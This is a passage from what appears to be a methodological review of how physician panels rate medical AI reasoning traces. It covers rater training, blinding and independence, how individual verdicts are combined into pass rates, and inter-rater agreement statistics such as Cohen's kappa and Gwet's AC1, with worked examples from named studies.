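Raters need practice because they start with different ideas of how serious an error has to be before a trace fails. If they settle on a standard while rating the real cases, they judge the early traces by one rule and the later ones by another. The FDA recommends that readers practise on a representative set of normal and abnormal cases that are not in the test set. A rater who sees a practice case again in the test may repeat the group's verdict. The amount of practice varies widely. The two physicians in *GPAgentBench-2K* had a briefing and two example cases.

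A short test after the practice can show whether each rater has understood the task. Researchers can include traces with obvious faults and retrain or exclude any rater who gives those traces a pass. They should set the passing mark for the test in advance, because otherwise they could drop raters whose verdicts they dislike.

Researchers can also repeat some items without telling the raters. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate medical answers, repeated items to measure how often each expert gave the same rating twice. If the repeats come late in a long session, a drop in consistency may be a sign of fatigue.

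Fatigue is a concern with traces because they are long and most of the text is usually unremarkable. The five students who worked on *MedAD-R1* had an average of about 26,000 traces each. These traces were short, but at 20 seconds apiece one pass would take each student about 145 hours, with an image to inspect and five properties to judge for each trace. The model had also regenerated about 29% of the final traces at least once, and someone had to read each new version. Shorter sessions help, as does showing each rater the traces in a separate random order, so that the verdicts they give when tired don't all fall on one system.

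How researchers assign traces to raters can also bias a comparison. If a strict rater happens to get most of the baseline's traces, the baseline will look worse than it is. Researchers can avoid this by having every rater judge both systems, but a rater may then remember a case from the first reading. The FDA advises at least four weeks between readings of the same case. Researchers can also show half the cases with one system first and half with the other, so that any effect of the reading session cancels out.

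Raters may also use AI themselves. The physicians in Brooks and colleagues' study reported using it in an average of 19% of their routine practice. Raters who are used to a chatbot's style may be more inclined to trust it, and those who ask a chatbot to assess a trace may submit its verdict as their own. In the study of rare blood diseases, physicians' scores improved after they saw a model's suggested diagnoses, and the significant differences between specialists and other doctors disappeared, which suggests that this influence could be strong. It helps a patient if the model is right, but it defeats the purpose of an independent panel. Researchers should therefore tell raters which outside sources they may use, and ask afterwards which ones they did use.

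### Hiding which system wrote the trace

Raters who know which traces come from the authors' new system may judge those traces more leniently. Blinding means withholding that information, and it should also hide automated graders' scores and other raters' verdicts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had three people label 50 items from identical packets that concealed the model's name and every machine verdict. *Publicly Accessible Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions About Spondylodiscitis* went further and did not tell its seven spine surgeons that AI had written the answers.

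Removing the model's name is often not enough to blind raters. In the thyroid study, Grok-3's traces ran to thousands of words and o3's to 144, so raters could tell them apart after reading a few. In the therapy study, blinded raters still identified the source more often than chance, both for the model's responses and for those by humans. Researchers can put all traces into the same layout and remove phrases that identify a model, but they can't shorten a trace without changing what the raters judge. At the end, they can ask raters to guess which system wrote each trace. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

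The two versions of CARE would have been easier to disguise than two unrelated models, since they differed only in the coordinator.

### MedAgent-R1's protocol

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) describe most of these steps for a single panel in *MedAgent-R1*. Their system searches medical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts, then answers a question with a list of claims. Each claim should cite a document the system found. The researchers wanted to know whether the documents supported the claims. They mainly compared two versions of the same model. Training rewarded one version for its final answers alone, and rewarded the other for a right answer only if its citations supported its claims.

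The panel had three board-certified physicians, two in internal medicine and one in emergency medicine, with a mean of eight years since residency. Chen and colleagues paid them standard consulting rates and obtained their informed consent. The evaluation went as follows:

1. The physicians calibrated their scoring on 20 practice examples.
2. The team drew 200 questions from a set of 800. They stratified the sample (chose set proportions) by difficulty, by medical topic and by whether their model had answered correctly, so the panel also saw reasoning behind wrong answers.
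3. Each physician worked alone on outputs in random order, without knowing which model had written them.
4. They scored each output from 1 to 5 for clinical accuracy, for how well the cited evidence supported the claims, and for safety.
5. They also flagged factual errors, logical errors, citation errors and safety concerns.

On use of evidence, the version trained to support its claims averaged 4.32 and the other 2.87. Both versions used the same layout, so format alone would have done little to help raters tell them apart. Chen and colleagues do not say how many outputs each physician scored or over what period. If each physician scored both versions on every question, that would be 400 outputs and 1,200 scores.

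The weak point is that the same three physicians had earlier written the reference claims for all 800 questions, listing what a good summary of the evidence should contain for each. Chen and colleagues ran the human evaluation after this work "to avoid anchoring effects", which kept the models' outputs from influencing the lists. But by the time the physicians rated an output, they had already settled on their own version of the right evidence, and they may have marked down a sound summary that differed from it.

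This is a reason to treat the scores as less independent than they look, but it probably doesn't explain a gap of almost a point and a half. The team also had two physicians judge 300 single claims against the documents they cited, which doesn't require a list of expected claims. They found no support for 29.9% of the claims from the version trained on answers alone and 5.2% of those from the other version. The sample included extra claims that an automated grader had rejected, so these percentages don't estimate the overall rates, but the difference is in the same direction as the gap in scores.

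### Keeping raters independent

The FDA advises that clinicians who set a study's reference answers should not also be its readers. The *CLR-voyance* team deliberately combined the two roles. Its four physicians edited the scoring criteria for each case and then used those criteria to grade the model, so they understood the task well but were not independent of the standard they applied.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows how a larger group can divide the work. Of 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals, two set the scope, seven wrote the scoring criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Everyone who wrote, reviewed or settled criteria declared any conflicts of interest involving the models, related products or organizations that write guidelines. Nobody with a direct conflict took part in the final decision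 on a criterion.

Authors and their colleagues are the easiest raters to find. The seven residents who rated answers in Eminovic and colleagues' study have the same initials as seven of the paper's authors. They scored the answers blind and had no evident stake in either company's model, so the risk of bias was modest. It would have been greater if the authors had built one of the models.

A rater with a stake in the results can also influence a majority vote. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* had two independent clinicians and the author label its 50 items. The author and one clinician agreed on 47 items, so the majority verdict on those items matched the author's, whatever the other clinician thought. The author therefore used the two clinicians' labels as the main reference and treated the majority verdict as secondary.

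### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI assembled a far larger panel for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations released in 2025. The panel had 262 physicians from 26 specialties, according to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that they had practised in 60 countries. A panel like this is much less likely to reflect the habits of one hospital or country than a panel of three physicians or 11 Stanford clinicians.

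The physicians did a different job from CARE's raters. They wrote 48,562 criteria for what a good or bad reply would contain, and a language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the replies against them (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026). Researchers can therefore test new models without calling the physicians back, but a model can receive a score without any physician reading its replies.

A large panel can still have ties to the developer. *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, published by Becker's, reported that about 260 physicians helped to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and that many of them had worked on HealthBench. Readers should know about this overlap, although it doesn't show that the criteria favour OpenAI's models. OpenAI's HealthBench report names the physicians, so outsiders can look them up.

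The 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, is smaller, with 525 cases according to *InclusionMed* (2026). It covers the tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each one over three phases. OpenAI chose examples that were difficult for its current models, so the scores don't measure how well those models do on typical questions.

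### Ethics review

Institutions differ on whether a rating study needs ethical approval. Eminovic and colleagues did not need it under their hospital's policy, because they used no patient data and did not count the raters as research participants. An ethics board at the Morehouse School of Medicine reviewed Brooks and colleagues' survey and exempted it from full review because the risk was minimal. The physicians still gave electronic consent.

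Even a low-risk study can cause trouble if nobody checks for ethical problems beforehand. Students and residents may find it hard to refuse a supervisor who needs raters. Their verdicts also record their mistakes, which they might not want a future employer to see. If the traces contain information about real patients, the raters need permission to read them.

### What a paper should report about its raters

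Most of this information fits in a paragraph and a small table. *PhysicianBench* lists each clinician's department and years of experience without giving names. A full account would include:

- whose judgement the panel represents, and the eligibility rules set before recruitment
- how the researchers found the raters, how many they approached, and how many declined, failed a test or dropped out
- each rater's degree, specialty, stage of training and years of practice, and how the researchers verified them
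- pay, consent and the outcome of any ethics review
- any ties to the authors or the developer, and whether a rater also wrote reference answers or criteria
- the exact instructions, the number of practice cases, and the results of any test
- how many traces each rater judged, in what order and over what period, and who judged which cases
- what the raters knew about the systems, and whether they could guess which one wrote a trace
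- which outside sources they used, including AI

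## How verdicts become a pass rate

The raters' verdicts form a grid, with a row for each trace and a column for each rater. To turn the grid into a single pass rate, researchers need a rule for combining the verdicts on each trace, and they have to decide which traces and verdicts to count. Either choice can change the pass rate by tens of percentage points.

### Five rules for the same verdicts

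Take an invented panel of three raters and five traces. Raters 2 and 3 ran out of time before they reached trace E.

| Trace | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 of 3 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 of 3 |
| D | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 of 3 |
| E | Fail | – | – | 0 of 1 |

Let *N* be the number of traces, *n* the number of verdicts on trace *i*, and *s* the number of those that are passes. For the adjudicated rate, another person decides every trace the raters disagreed on, and *a* is 1 if the final verdict is a pass and 0 if not. Suppose this person passes C and fails B and D.

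| Rule | Formula | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts pooled | $\sum_i s_i \,/\, \sum_i n_i$ | 8 of 13 verdicts | 61.5% |
| Mean of case rates | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i/n_i$ | (1 + ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅓ + 0) ÷ 5 | 53.3% |
| Majority vote | share of traces with $s_i > n_i/2$ | A, B and C | 60% |
| Unanimous pass | share of traces with $s_i = n_i$ | A only | 20% |
| Adjudicated verdict | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i$ | A and C | 40% |

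A paper could truthfully report any of these as "the pass rate". The pooled rate and the mean of case rates differ only because trace E is missing verdicts. If raters 2 and 3 had also failed it, both rates would be 53.3%. Pooling gives more weight to traces with more verdicts, so the pooled rate goes up if raters tend to skip bad traces.

The mean of case rates estimates how likely a randomly chosen rater is to accept a randomly chosen trace. This is probably the most useful figure for a clinician who will read traces alone. A majority vote is more like a committee's decision, and it doesn't show how close the vote was. In *Better to Ask in English* (2023), for example, three annotators answered yes or no to whether they agreed with GPT-3.5's reasoning and its classification of an answer, and a two-to-one majority counted the same as full agreement. Adjudication gives one person the final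 say on the traces that are hardest to judge.

The number of raters also affects the majority and unanimous rates. Suppose every trace has an 80% chance of passing with each rater, independently. The pooled rate will be about 80% for a panel of any size. With three raters, about 90% of traces will pass by majority and 51% unanimously. With nine raters, the number on CARE's panel, those figures become 98% and 13%. Real raters tend to object to the same traces, which makes the differences smaller, but a majority rate from nine raters is still not comparable with one from three.

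### The effect of a tie-breaker

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how much the rule can matter with real physicians. Five board-certified physicians answered 90 of the difficult multiple-choice questions that AI models had written for a test called MedEvalArena. They did not rate reasoning traces, so a "pass" here is a physician's own correct answer, but the counting works the same way.

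One physician answered each of 30 questions, and two physicians answered each of the other 60. When the two disagreed, a third panel member, who could not see their answers, broke the tie. The physicians got 73.3% of the single-rated questions right (22 of 30) and 91.7% of the double-rated ones (55 of 60).

The two groups contained different questions, so difficulty or chance may explain some of the gap. The tie-breaker also made a large difference. The paired physicians agreed on only 41 of the 60 questions. At most 19 of the 55 final right answers can have come from tie-breaks, so both physicians must have been right on at least 36 questions and at most 41. This gives a range for the other rules on the same 60 questions:

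| Rule | Physicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both physicians right | 60–68% |
| All answers pooled | 76–84% |
| Third physician breaks ties | 91.7% |

The pooled range is not far above the 73.3% for single-rated questions. A third opinion raises the rate because a physician who is usually right will settle most disagreements correctly. The overall physician accuracy of 85.6% (77 of 90) combines questions scored in both ways, so it describes neither a physician working alone nor a panel with a tie-breaker.

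Panels with an even number of members need a rule for ties. Prem and colleagues compared the physicians with six AI models, and counted the models as right on a question if at least three of the six were. A three-three tie therefore counted as correct, and the models' combined score was 94.4%. The same six models had earlier voted on whether each question was valid, but that vote required at least four in favour, so a tie meant rejection. Both rules are defensible, but readers need to know which one was used.

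### Checking CARE's denominator

The number of passes must be a whole number, so readers can check a percentage against the number of traces or verdicts behind it. Du and colleagues reported pass rates of 82.14% for CARE with GPT-5 as coordinator and 73.94% with GPT-4o. Based on their design, the denominator could be the 35 cases, or 315 verdicts if nine raters each judged every case.

| Denominator | Closest to 82.14% | Closest to 73.94% |
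|---|---|---|
| 35 cases | 29 passes, 82.86% | 26 passes, 74.29% |
| 315 verdicts | 259 passes, 82.22% | 233 passes, 73.97% |

None of these matches, so the published figures can't be rebuilt from the design the team describes. Other denominators can produce one figure at a time. Twenty-three passes out of 28 make 82.14%, while 73.94% requires at least 142 verdicts, so the GPT-4o figure can't be a simple count of how many of 35 traces passed, whether by majority or by unanimous vote. No single number of verdicts up to 315 produces both percentages, so if both are simple proportions within that limit, the two versions of CARE must have received different numbers of verdicts. For example, 115 passes out of 140 and 105 out of 142 would fit, but so would many other pairs.

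This could have an ordinary explanation. Some raters may have skipped cases, the website may have failed to save some verdicts, or the team may have averaged several rates. If every rater judged every case, averaging over raters or over cases would give the pooled rate, so it would not explain the figures. Averaging over the four test sets could explain them, because thirty-five cases can't divide equally among four sets, and a split of ten, nine, eight and eight could produce both percentages. Du and colleagues gave each test set equal weight when they calculated CARE's overall answer accuracy, so they may have done the same with the pass rates.

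Readers can't tell what 82.14% is a percentage of. Reporting the number of passes and verdicts for each version would have made this clear. Nothing about the mismatch suggests misconduct.

### What to do with "uncertain"

If raters have a third label, such as "uncertain", researchers have to decide how to count it. Kohli and colleagues counted uncertain segments as problems, which left 52% correct. The share would have been 68% if they had dropped those segments, and 76% if they had counted them as acceptable.

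Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, drop them. They calculate the error rate for steps as:

$$\text{Step-error rate} = \frac{n_{\text{error}}}{n_{\text{error}} + n_{\text{correct}}}$$

The pass rate for steps is one minus this number. The team used it to study distillation, in which a small "student" model (here Qwen3-8B) learns by imitating the reasoning traces of a stronger "teacher" (here DeepSeek-V3.2). They tested the student before and after training on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The language model Kimi-K2.6 labelled each step without seeing the rest of the trace.

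The student's answers improved over training, but its reasoning got worse. Accuracy, measured by taking the most common of 64 sampled answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, while the step-error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's own traces had a step-error rate of 17.3%, so the student's errors were not simply copied from the teacher. On one question, the student chose the right answer both before and after training, but the trained version confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

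Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to pick the right option and to write like an expert without gaining the knowledge to support each claim. Part of the problem came from the 4.3% of training traces in which the teacher had seen the correct answer and reasoned towards it. Removing those traces cut the average increase in errors per question from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points on the first 500 questions.

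Two clinical experts also labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. The student's error rate rose from 22.8% to 35.8% by one expert's labels and from 23.7% to 36.6% by the other's. The sample had equal numbers of steps from five types, such as ruling out an option, but some types are much more common than others in the traces. The team therefore gave more weight to verdicts on the more common types, so that these rates would reflect the traces as a whole.

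The treatment of uncertain steps mattered little for Kimi-K2.6, which gave that label to about 9% of the student's steps. A second grader, GLM-4-32B, used it for more than 60%. The step-error rates under three rules are:

| Grader and student | Uncertain steps dropped | Counted as correct | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6, before training | 30.6% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6, after training | 50.3% | 45.9% | 54.7% |
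| GLM-4-32B, before training | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4-32B, after training | 17.3% | 5.3% | 74.5% |

Errors increase under every rule, which supports the main finding. But the increase for GLM-4-32B ranges from 1.6 to 9.9 points depending on the rule, and its rates are poor estimates of how many steps are wrong. A paper that drops uncertain labels should report how many there were.

### Rates for steps and rates for traces

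A pass rate for steps is usually much higher than one for whole traces. If 95% of steps are sound and errors occur independently, only about 66% of eight-step traces have no errors. In practice, errors probably cluster in the same traces, so the share of error-free traces would be higher.

The rate also depends on how researchers divide a trace into steps. On the first 500 questions, Jiang and colleagues' student had a step-error rate of 31.0% before training when its traces were split mainly at numbered steps, but 60.1% when the same traces were split into chunks of sentences. The second rate was higher because each chunk could contain several claims, and one false claim made the whole chunk an error. Step-error rates from studies with different splitting rules are therefore not comparable, though comparing two models within one study can still be fair. With the sentence chunks, the trained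 student still did worse than the untrained one, by an average of 13.4 points per question.

Researchers who rate steps also have to choose between pooling steps across questions and averaging by question. The pooled step-error rate across all 1,273 questions rose by 19.8 points, while the average rise per question was 16.1 points. Pooling gives more weight to questions with long traces. Averaging avoids this by weighting questions equally, but it covers only the 1,086 questions for which both versions had at least one step that the grader labelled correct or wrong.

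### Rating only the right answers

All 35 of CARE's cases had correct answers. The pass rate therefore estimates the chance that a trace is sound given that the answer is right, which statisticians call a conditional probability. To estimate how often the system gives both a right answer and a sound trace, multiply by its accuracy:

$$P(\text{right and sound}) = P(\text{right}) \times P(\text{sound} \mid \text{right})$$

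CARE's accuracy was 77.5% with GPT-5 as coordinator and 73.3% with GPT-4o. Multiplying accuracy by pass rate gives 0.775 × 0.821 ≈ 0.64 for the GPT-5 version and 0.733 × 0.739 ≈ 0.54 for the GPT-4o version. By this estimate, the GPT-5 version gives a right answer with reasoning that a rater would accept on about 64 questions in 100, compared with 54 for the GPT-4o version. This gap is slightly wider than the gap in pass rates because the GPT-5 version also gave more right answers.

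These figures are rough, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The pass rate and the accuracy have to describe the same mix of questions. The accuracy figures give the four test sets equal weight, but Du and colleagues do not report how many of the 35 cases came from each set. CARE with GPT-5 answered 98% of questions correctly on one set, which had 3,000 questions, and 61% on another. If most of the rated cases came from the large, easy set, the pass rate may be too high for the rest.
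- The rated GPT-4o traces have to be a random sample of that version's own correct answers, which the appendix does not establish.
- A pass has to mean that the trace is sound. If raters miss errors, both products are too high.

A comparison of conditional pass rates can also favour the worse system. Suppose system A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has sound traces for 72 of them, a pass rate of 80%. System B answers 50 correctly and has sound traces for 45 of them, a pass rate of 90%. System B has the higher pass rate, although system A gives a right answer with sound reasoning on 27 more questions.

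In Jin and colleagues' study of GPT-4V, physicians reviewed the traces for all 169 correct answers. They found flaws in 35.5% of them, so about 109 of the 207 questions (53%) had a right answer and a trace without a flaw. This direct count involves less guesswork than multiplying rates from different samples.

Traces behind right answers also tend to be better than those behind wrong ones. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the student answered 784 questions correctly both before and after training, and its step-error rate on them rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. On the 207 questions it got wrong both times, the rate rose from 49.4% to 74.8%. The grader could see the answer key, which may have made it harsher on reasoning that led to a wrong option. Even so, a panel that sees only right answers will probably overrate a system's overall reasoning. Removing the wrong answers would not have hidden the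 increase in errors after training, since it was still large among the right answers.

Researchers comparing two systems can keep only the questions that both answered correctly. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) did this before asking physicians to compare its system's reasoning with GPT-5.1's. It sampled medical questions in Japanese, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, and 40 pairs of answers remained. Both systems' traces then concern the same questions, so neither gains from having easier ones. But this rule removes every question that either system got wrong, so the result doesn't describe reasoning on those harder cases.

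Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, focused more on failures. Two doctors first examined 20 questions that the team's best model had got wrong and identified three likely sources of error. The team then randomly sampled another 75 traces for 11 doctors to review in English, Italian or Spanish. A single doctor read each trace and checked whether it used the relevant details in the question, whether it contained errors of medical knowledge and whether it contained errors of logic.

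Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that lack of medical knowledge was the main problem, but they give no correctness rates or counts of the doctors' answers. Anyone calculating a pass rate from those answers would first have to reverse the answers to two of the questions, since "yes" is good for the use of details but bad for the two kinds of mistake. They would also need to know how many of the 75 traces led to a wrong answer, because the sample was part of an analysis of the model's remaining errors and its pass rate might not be comparable with one based on right answers, such as CARE's. Only one doctor judged each trace, so the pooled, majority and unanimous rates would be the same, and nobody could tell how often a second doctor would have disagreed.

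## How far raters agree

If two doctors judge the same trace differently, the pass rate depends partly on which doctor the researchers asked. To find out how much, researchers have two or more raters judge the same items independently and then calculate inter-rater agreement, either as a raw percentage or as a figure corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. With a larger panel, researchers can average it over every pair of raters. The measure is easy to understand but doesn't account for chance agreement. Two raters who each pass 90% of traces at random, without reading them, will agree on about 82%, because they will both pass about 81% and both fail about 1%.

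Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two raters' pass rates. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is the agreement expected if both raters kept those pass rates but gave their verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

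Other designs need other measures:

| Measure | Use | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered grades | Treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, with the same number of verdicts on each item | Uses the formula for kappa, with agreement averaged over pairs |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, labels or scores, some verdicts missing | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) |
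| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items |

In the MedAD-R1 study, Zhang and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for three language models that judged which answer a trace supported. Pairs of models agreed 89.9% of the time. The models had five labels to choose from and used them about equally often, so chance agreement was only 20% and kappa was 0.87. The same raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.66 on CARE's True/False scale, because at CARE's pass rate of 82%, two raters would agree by chance about 71% of the time.

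Researchers often describe kappa using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. A confidence interval is more useful, but the statistician Kilem Gwet argues in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula in widely used software does not give valid intervals for Fleiss' kappa.

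### How a high pass rate lowers kappa

Suppose that in each of two studies, two raters judge 100 traces and agree on 84 of them. In one study each rater passes 90 traces, and in the other each passes 50.

| | Each passes 90 | Each passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 82 | 42 |
| Only rater 1 passes | 8 | 8 |
| Only rater 2 passes | 8 | 8 |
| Both fail | 2 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
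| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Statisticians call the drop from 0.68 to 0.11 the kappa paradox. Most studies of reasoning traces report high pass rates, so kappa can be low even when the raters seldom disagree.

Still, the low kappa in the first study reflects a weakness. When rater 1 fails a trace in that study, rater 2 also fails it only two times in ten, compared with 42 times in 50 in the second study. If the panel is meant to find flawed traces, the raters in the first study do badly, because they rarely agree on which traces are flawed.

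Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1, which he describes in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* as a "paradox-resistant alternative". It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For *K* labels, with $\pi_k$ as the average share of verdicts that use label *k*, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives it as:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

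With a 90% pass rate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.18 under AC1 instead of 0.82 under Cohen's kappa, so AC1 comes to 0.80. Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients and favoured AC1 (*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, 2013).

The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when the raters' judgments are unrelated. The two raters in the earlier example, who pass 90% of traces at random, agree on 82% of them, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78. If raw agreement stays the same, AC1 also rises as the pass rate moves away from 50%, so it still depends on the pass rate, though differently from kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying Landis and Koch's labels to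 AC1, because its scale and kappa's are not comparable.

No single coefficient solves this problem. For two raters, the best approach is to publish the four counts at the top of the table, since readers can calculate any of the measures from them. For a larger panel, researchers can publish the full grid of verdicts.

### Measured agreement on medical reasoning

Jin and colleagues obtained a second opinion on GPT-4V's traces for the 34 questions in general internal medicine. Cohen's kappa between the physicians was 0.470 for the image descriptions, 0.562 for the recalled knowledge and 0.698 for the reasoning. Agreement was lowest on the image descriptions, where GPT-4V made the most mistakes. With only 34 cases, though, the differences between the three figures could be due to chance.

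Kappa for the physicians' own answers, given without outside resources, was 0.523. They may have agreed more on the reasoning because both had read the journal's official explanation by then.

In a much larger study, *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant errors in medical reasoning, then asked physicians to check and correct the labels marking which steps were wrong. For 1,000 of the items, two physicians did this independently. They agreed on 84.71% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.669 to 0.713).

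These figures are close to the even-split example above and imply that the physicians marked nearly as many steps wrong as right. Traces without planted errors would usually have a higher share of sound steps, so the same raw agreement would give a lower kappa. Both physicians also started from the same proposed labels. Two people who accepted every label without reading the trace would have agreed perfectly, so 0.691 may overstate how well the physicians would agree without those labels.

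For MedAD-R1, two annotators independently checked 1,000 of the finished training traces for five properties. Zhang and colleagues report an average raw agreement of 93.56%. Kappa ranged from 0.768 for whether the image supported the reasoning to 0.872 for whether the reasoning addressed the question.

These kappas are surprisingly high, given that every finished trace was supposed to have passed an earlier review on the same five properties. If each annotator had passed 95% of the traces for image support, their 91.2% agreement on that property would give a kappa of only about 0.07. For the kappa to be 0.768, each must have failed roughly a quarter of the traces. Either the earlier reviewers let many weak traces through, the two annotators applied a stricter standard, or one of the figures is wrong.

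### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree because one of them has made a mistake, because the question is vague, or because competent clinicians hold different views. The chest-pain trace could produce all three. A rater who passes step 2 despite its anatomy error has made a mistake. Two raters who notice the error may still disagree if the question is unclear about whether one error should fail the whole trace. And if the trace recommended blood thinners before a scan had confirmed the clot, two competent clinicians might weigh the risk of bleeding differently.

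The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. More training or a better-qualified rater can reduce mistakes, and clearer instructions can fix a vague question. A real difference in clinical judgement is a finding about the trace, and researchers should report it.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The physicians judged whether AI replies to health questions met set criteria, such as asking for missing information. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had only two raters. Since they passed 77% of items overall, the kappa is a little under 0.4.

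Missing information had the clearest effect. Other physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians were no more likely to disagree when the medicine itself was uncertain. Perhaps they could agree that a reply handled the uncertainty well even if they would have treated the patient differently. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. These results suggest that clearer cases and questions would reduce disagreement, but only to a limited extent, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

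Differences in strictness explained little of the disagreement between physicians. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians with similar pass rates can still fail different replies, so excluding the harshest rater may barely improve a panel's agreement.

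Most of the disagreement remained unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but no physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Eight clinicians and one guideline

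Clinicians can also disagree widely on a task with published rules. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to sort 30 invented patients into three levels of cardiovascular risk under European guidelines. Three senior cardiologists set the reference answers.

The eight clinicians' weighted kappas with the reference ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Across all 240 ratings, kappa was 0.52, with a confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.67. Agreement among the clinicians themselves was 0.44 on AC2, the weighted version of AC1. No clinician confused the lowest risk level with the highest, so every error was by one level.

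The guidelines give a formula and thresholds for most of these patients and fixed rules for the rest. This leaves less room for legitimate differences in judgement than an open-ended case would, so much of the spread was probably error. The clinicians were classifying patients, not rating reasoning traces, but the range suggests that using one rater per case is risky. A clinician at 0.15 and another at 0.93 could both meet the same eligibility rule, which here was more than three years of clinical experience.

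### What discussion and adjudication repair

After independent rating, researchers often ask raters to discuss their disagreements or have another expert decide. Discussion works well for slips, because a rater who overlooked a line in the case will usually change the verdict once a colleague points it out. It can also reveal that two raters understood the question differently. If so, researchers should rewrite the question and have the affected traces rated again.

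Real differences in judgement are harder to settle by discussion. The raters may compromise, or the junior one may give in, and the final label then looks as certain as one they all accepted from the start. The three cardiologists who set the reference for the risk study initially disagreed on three of the 30 patients and resolved all three by discussion. Because Ferreira Santos and colleagues report this, readers know that a tenth of the reference was open to argument.

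The rule for settling disagreements can also shift the results. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had six family physicians work in pairs to score answers by AI models and Kenyan clinicians from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. If two scores differed by more than a point, the panel held a consensus meeting, and if that failed, a third member decided. If they differed by one point, the team kept the lower score. If one physician in a pair gave every answer a 4 and the other gave every answer a 5, the recorded average would be 4.0, although the mean of their scores would be 4.5.

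The weighted kappas in that study ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, depending on the quality being rated and who had written the answer. The models averaged above 4 on every quality, and weighted kappa falls when scores cluster near the top of a scale, just as ordinary kappa falls when the pass rate is high. But the averages alone don't show that the physicians often agreed little better than chance on which answers deserved higher scores.

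To settle the labels, Zheng and colleagues had a second physician check the first one's work, then accepted a correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They dropped 1,600 of 14,982 items because the corrections didn't meet this standard. This may have removed some of the physicians' mistakes, but it probably also removed cases where the physicians were right and the models were wrong.

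Researchers have to measure agreement before raters settle their disagreements. Once the two raters in the earlier example have resolved all 16 of theirs, they agree on all 100 traces and kappa is 1, whatever it was before. That kappa would not show how often two doctors working alone would reach the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both calculated agreement from the independent verdicts. Researchers should also keep those verdicts and report how many changed, in which direction and for which rater, because the consensus is mostly one person's opinion if the other raters nearly always defer to the senior one.

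### Agreement on a wrong verdict

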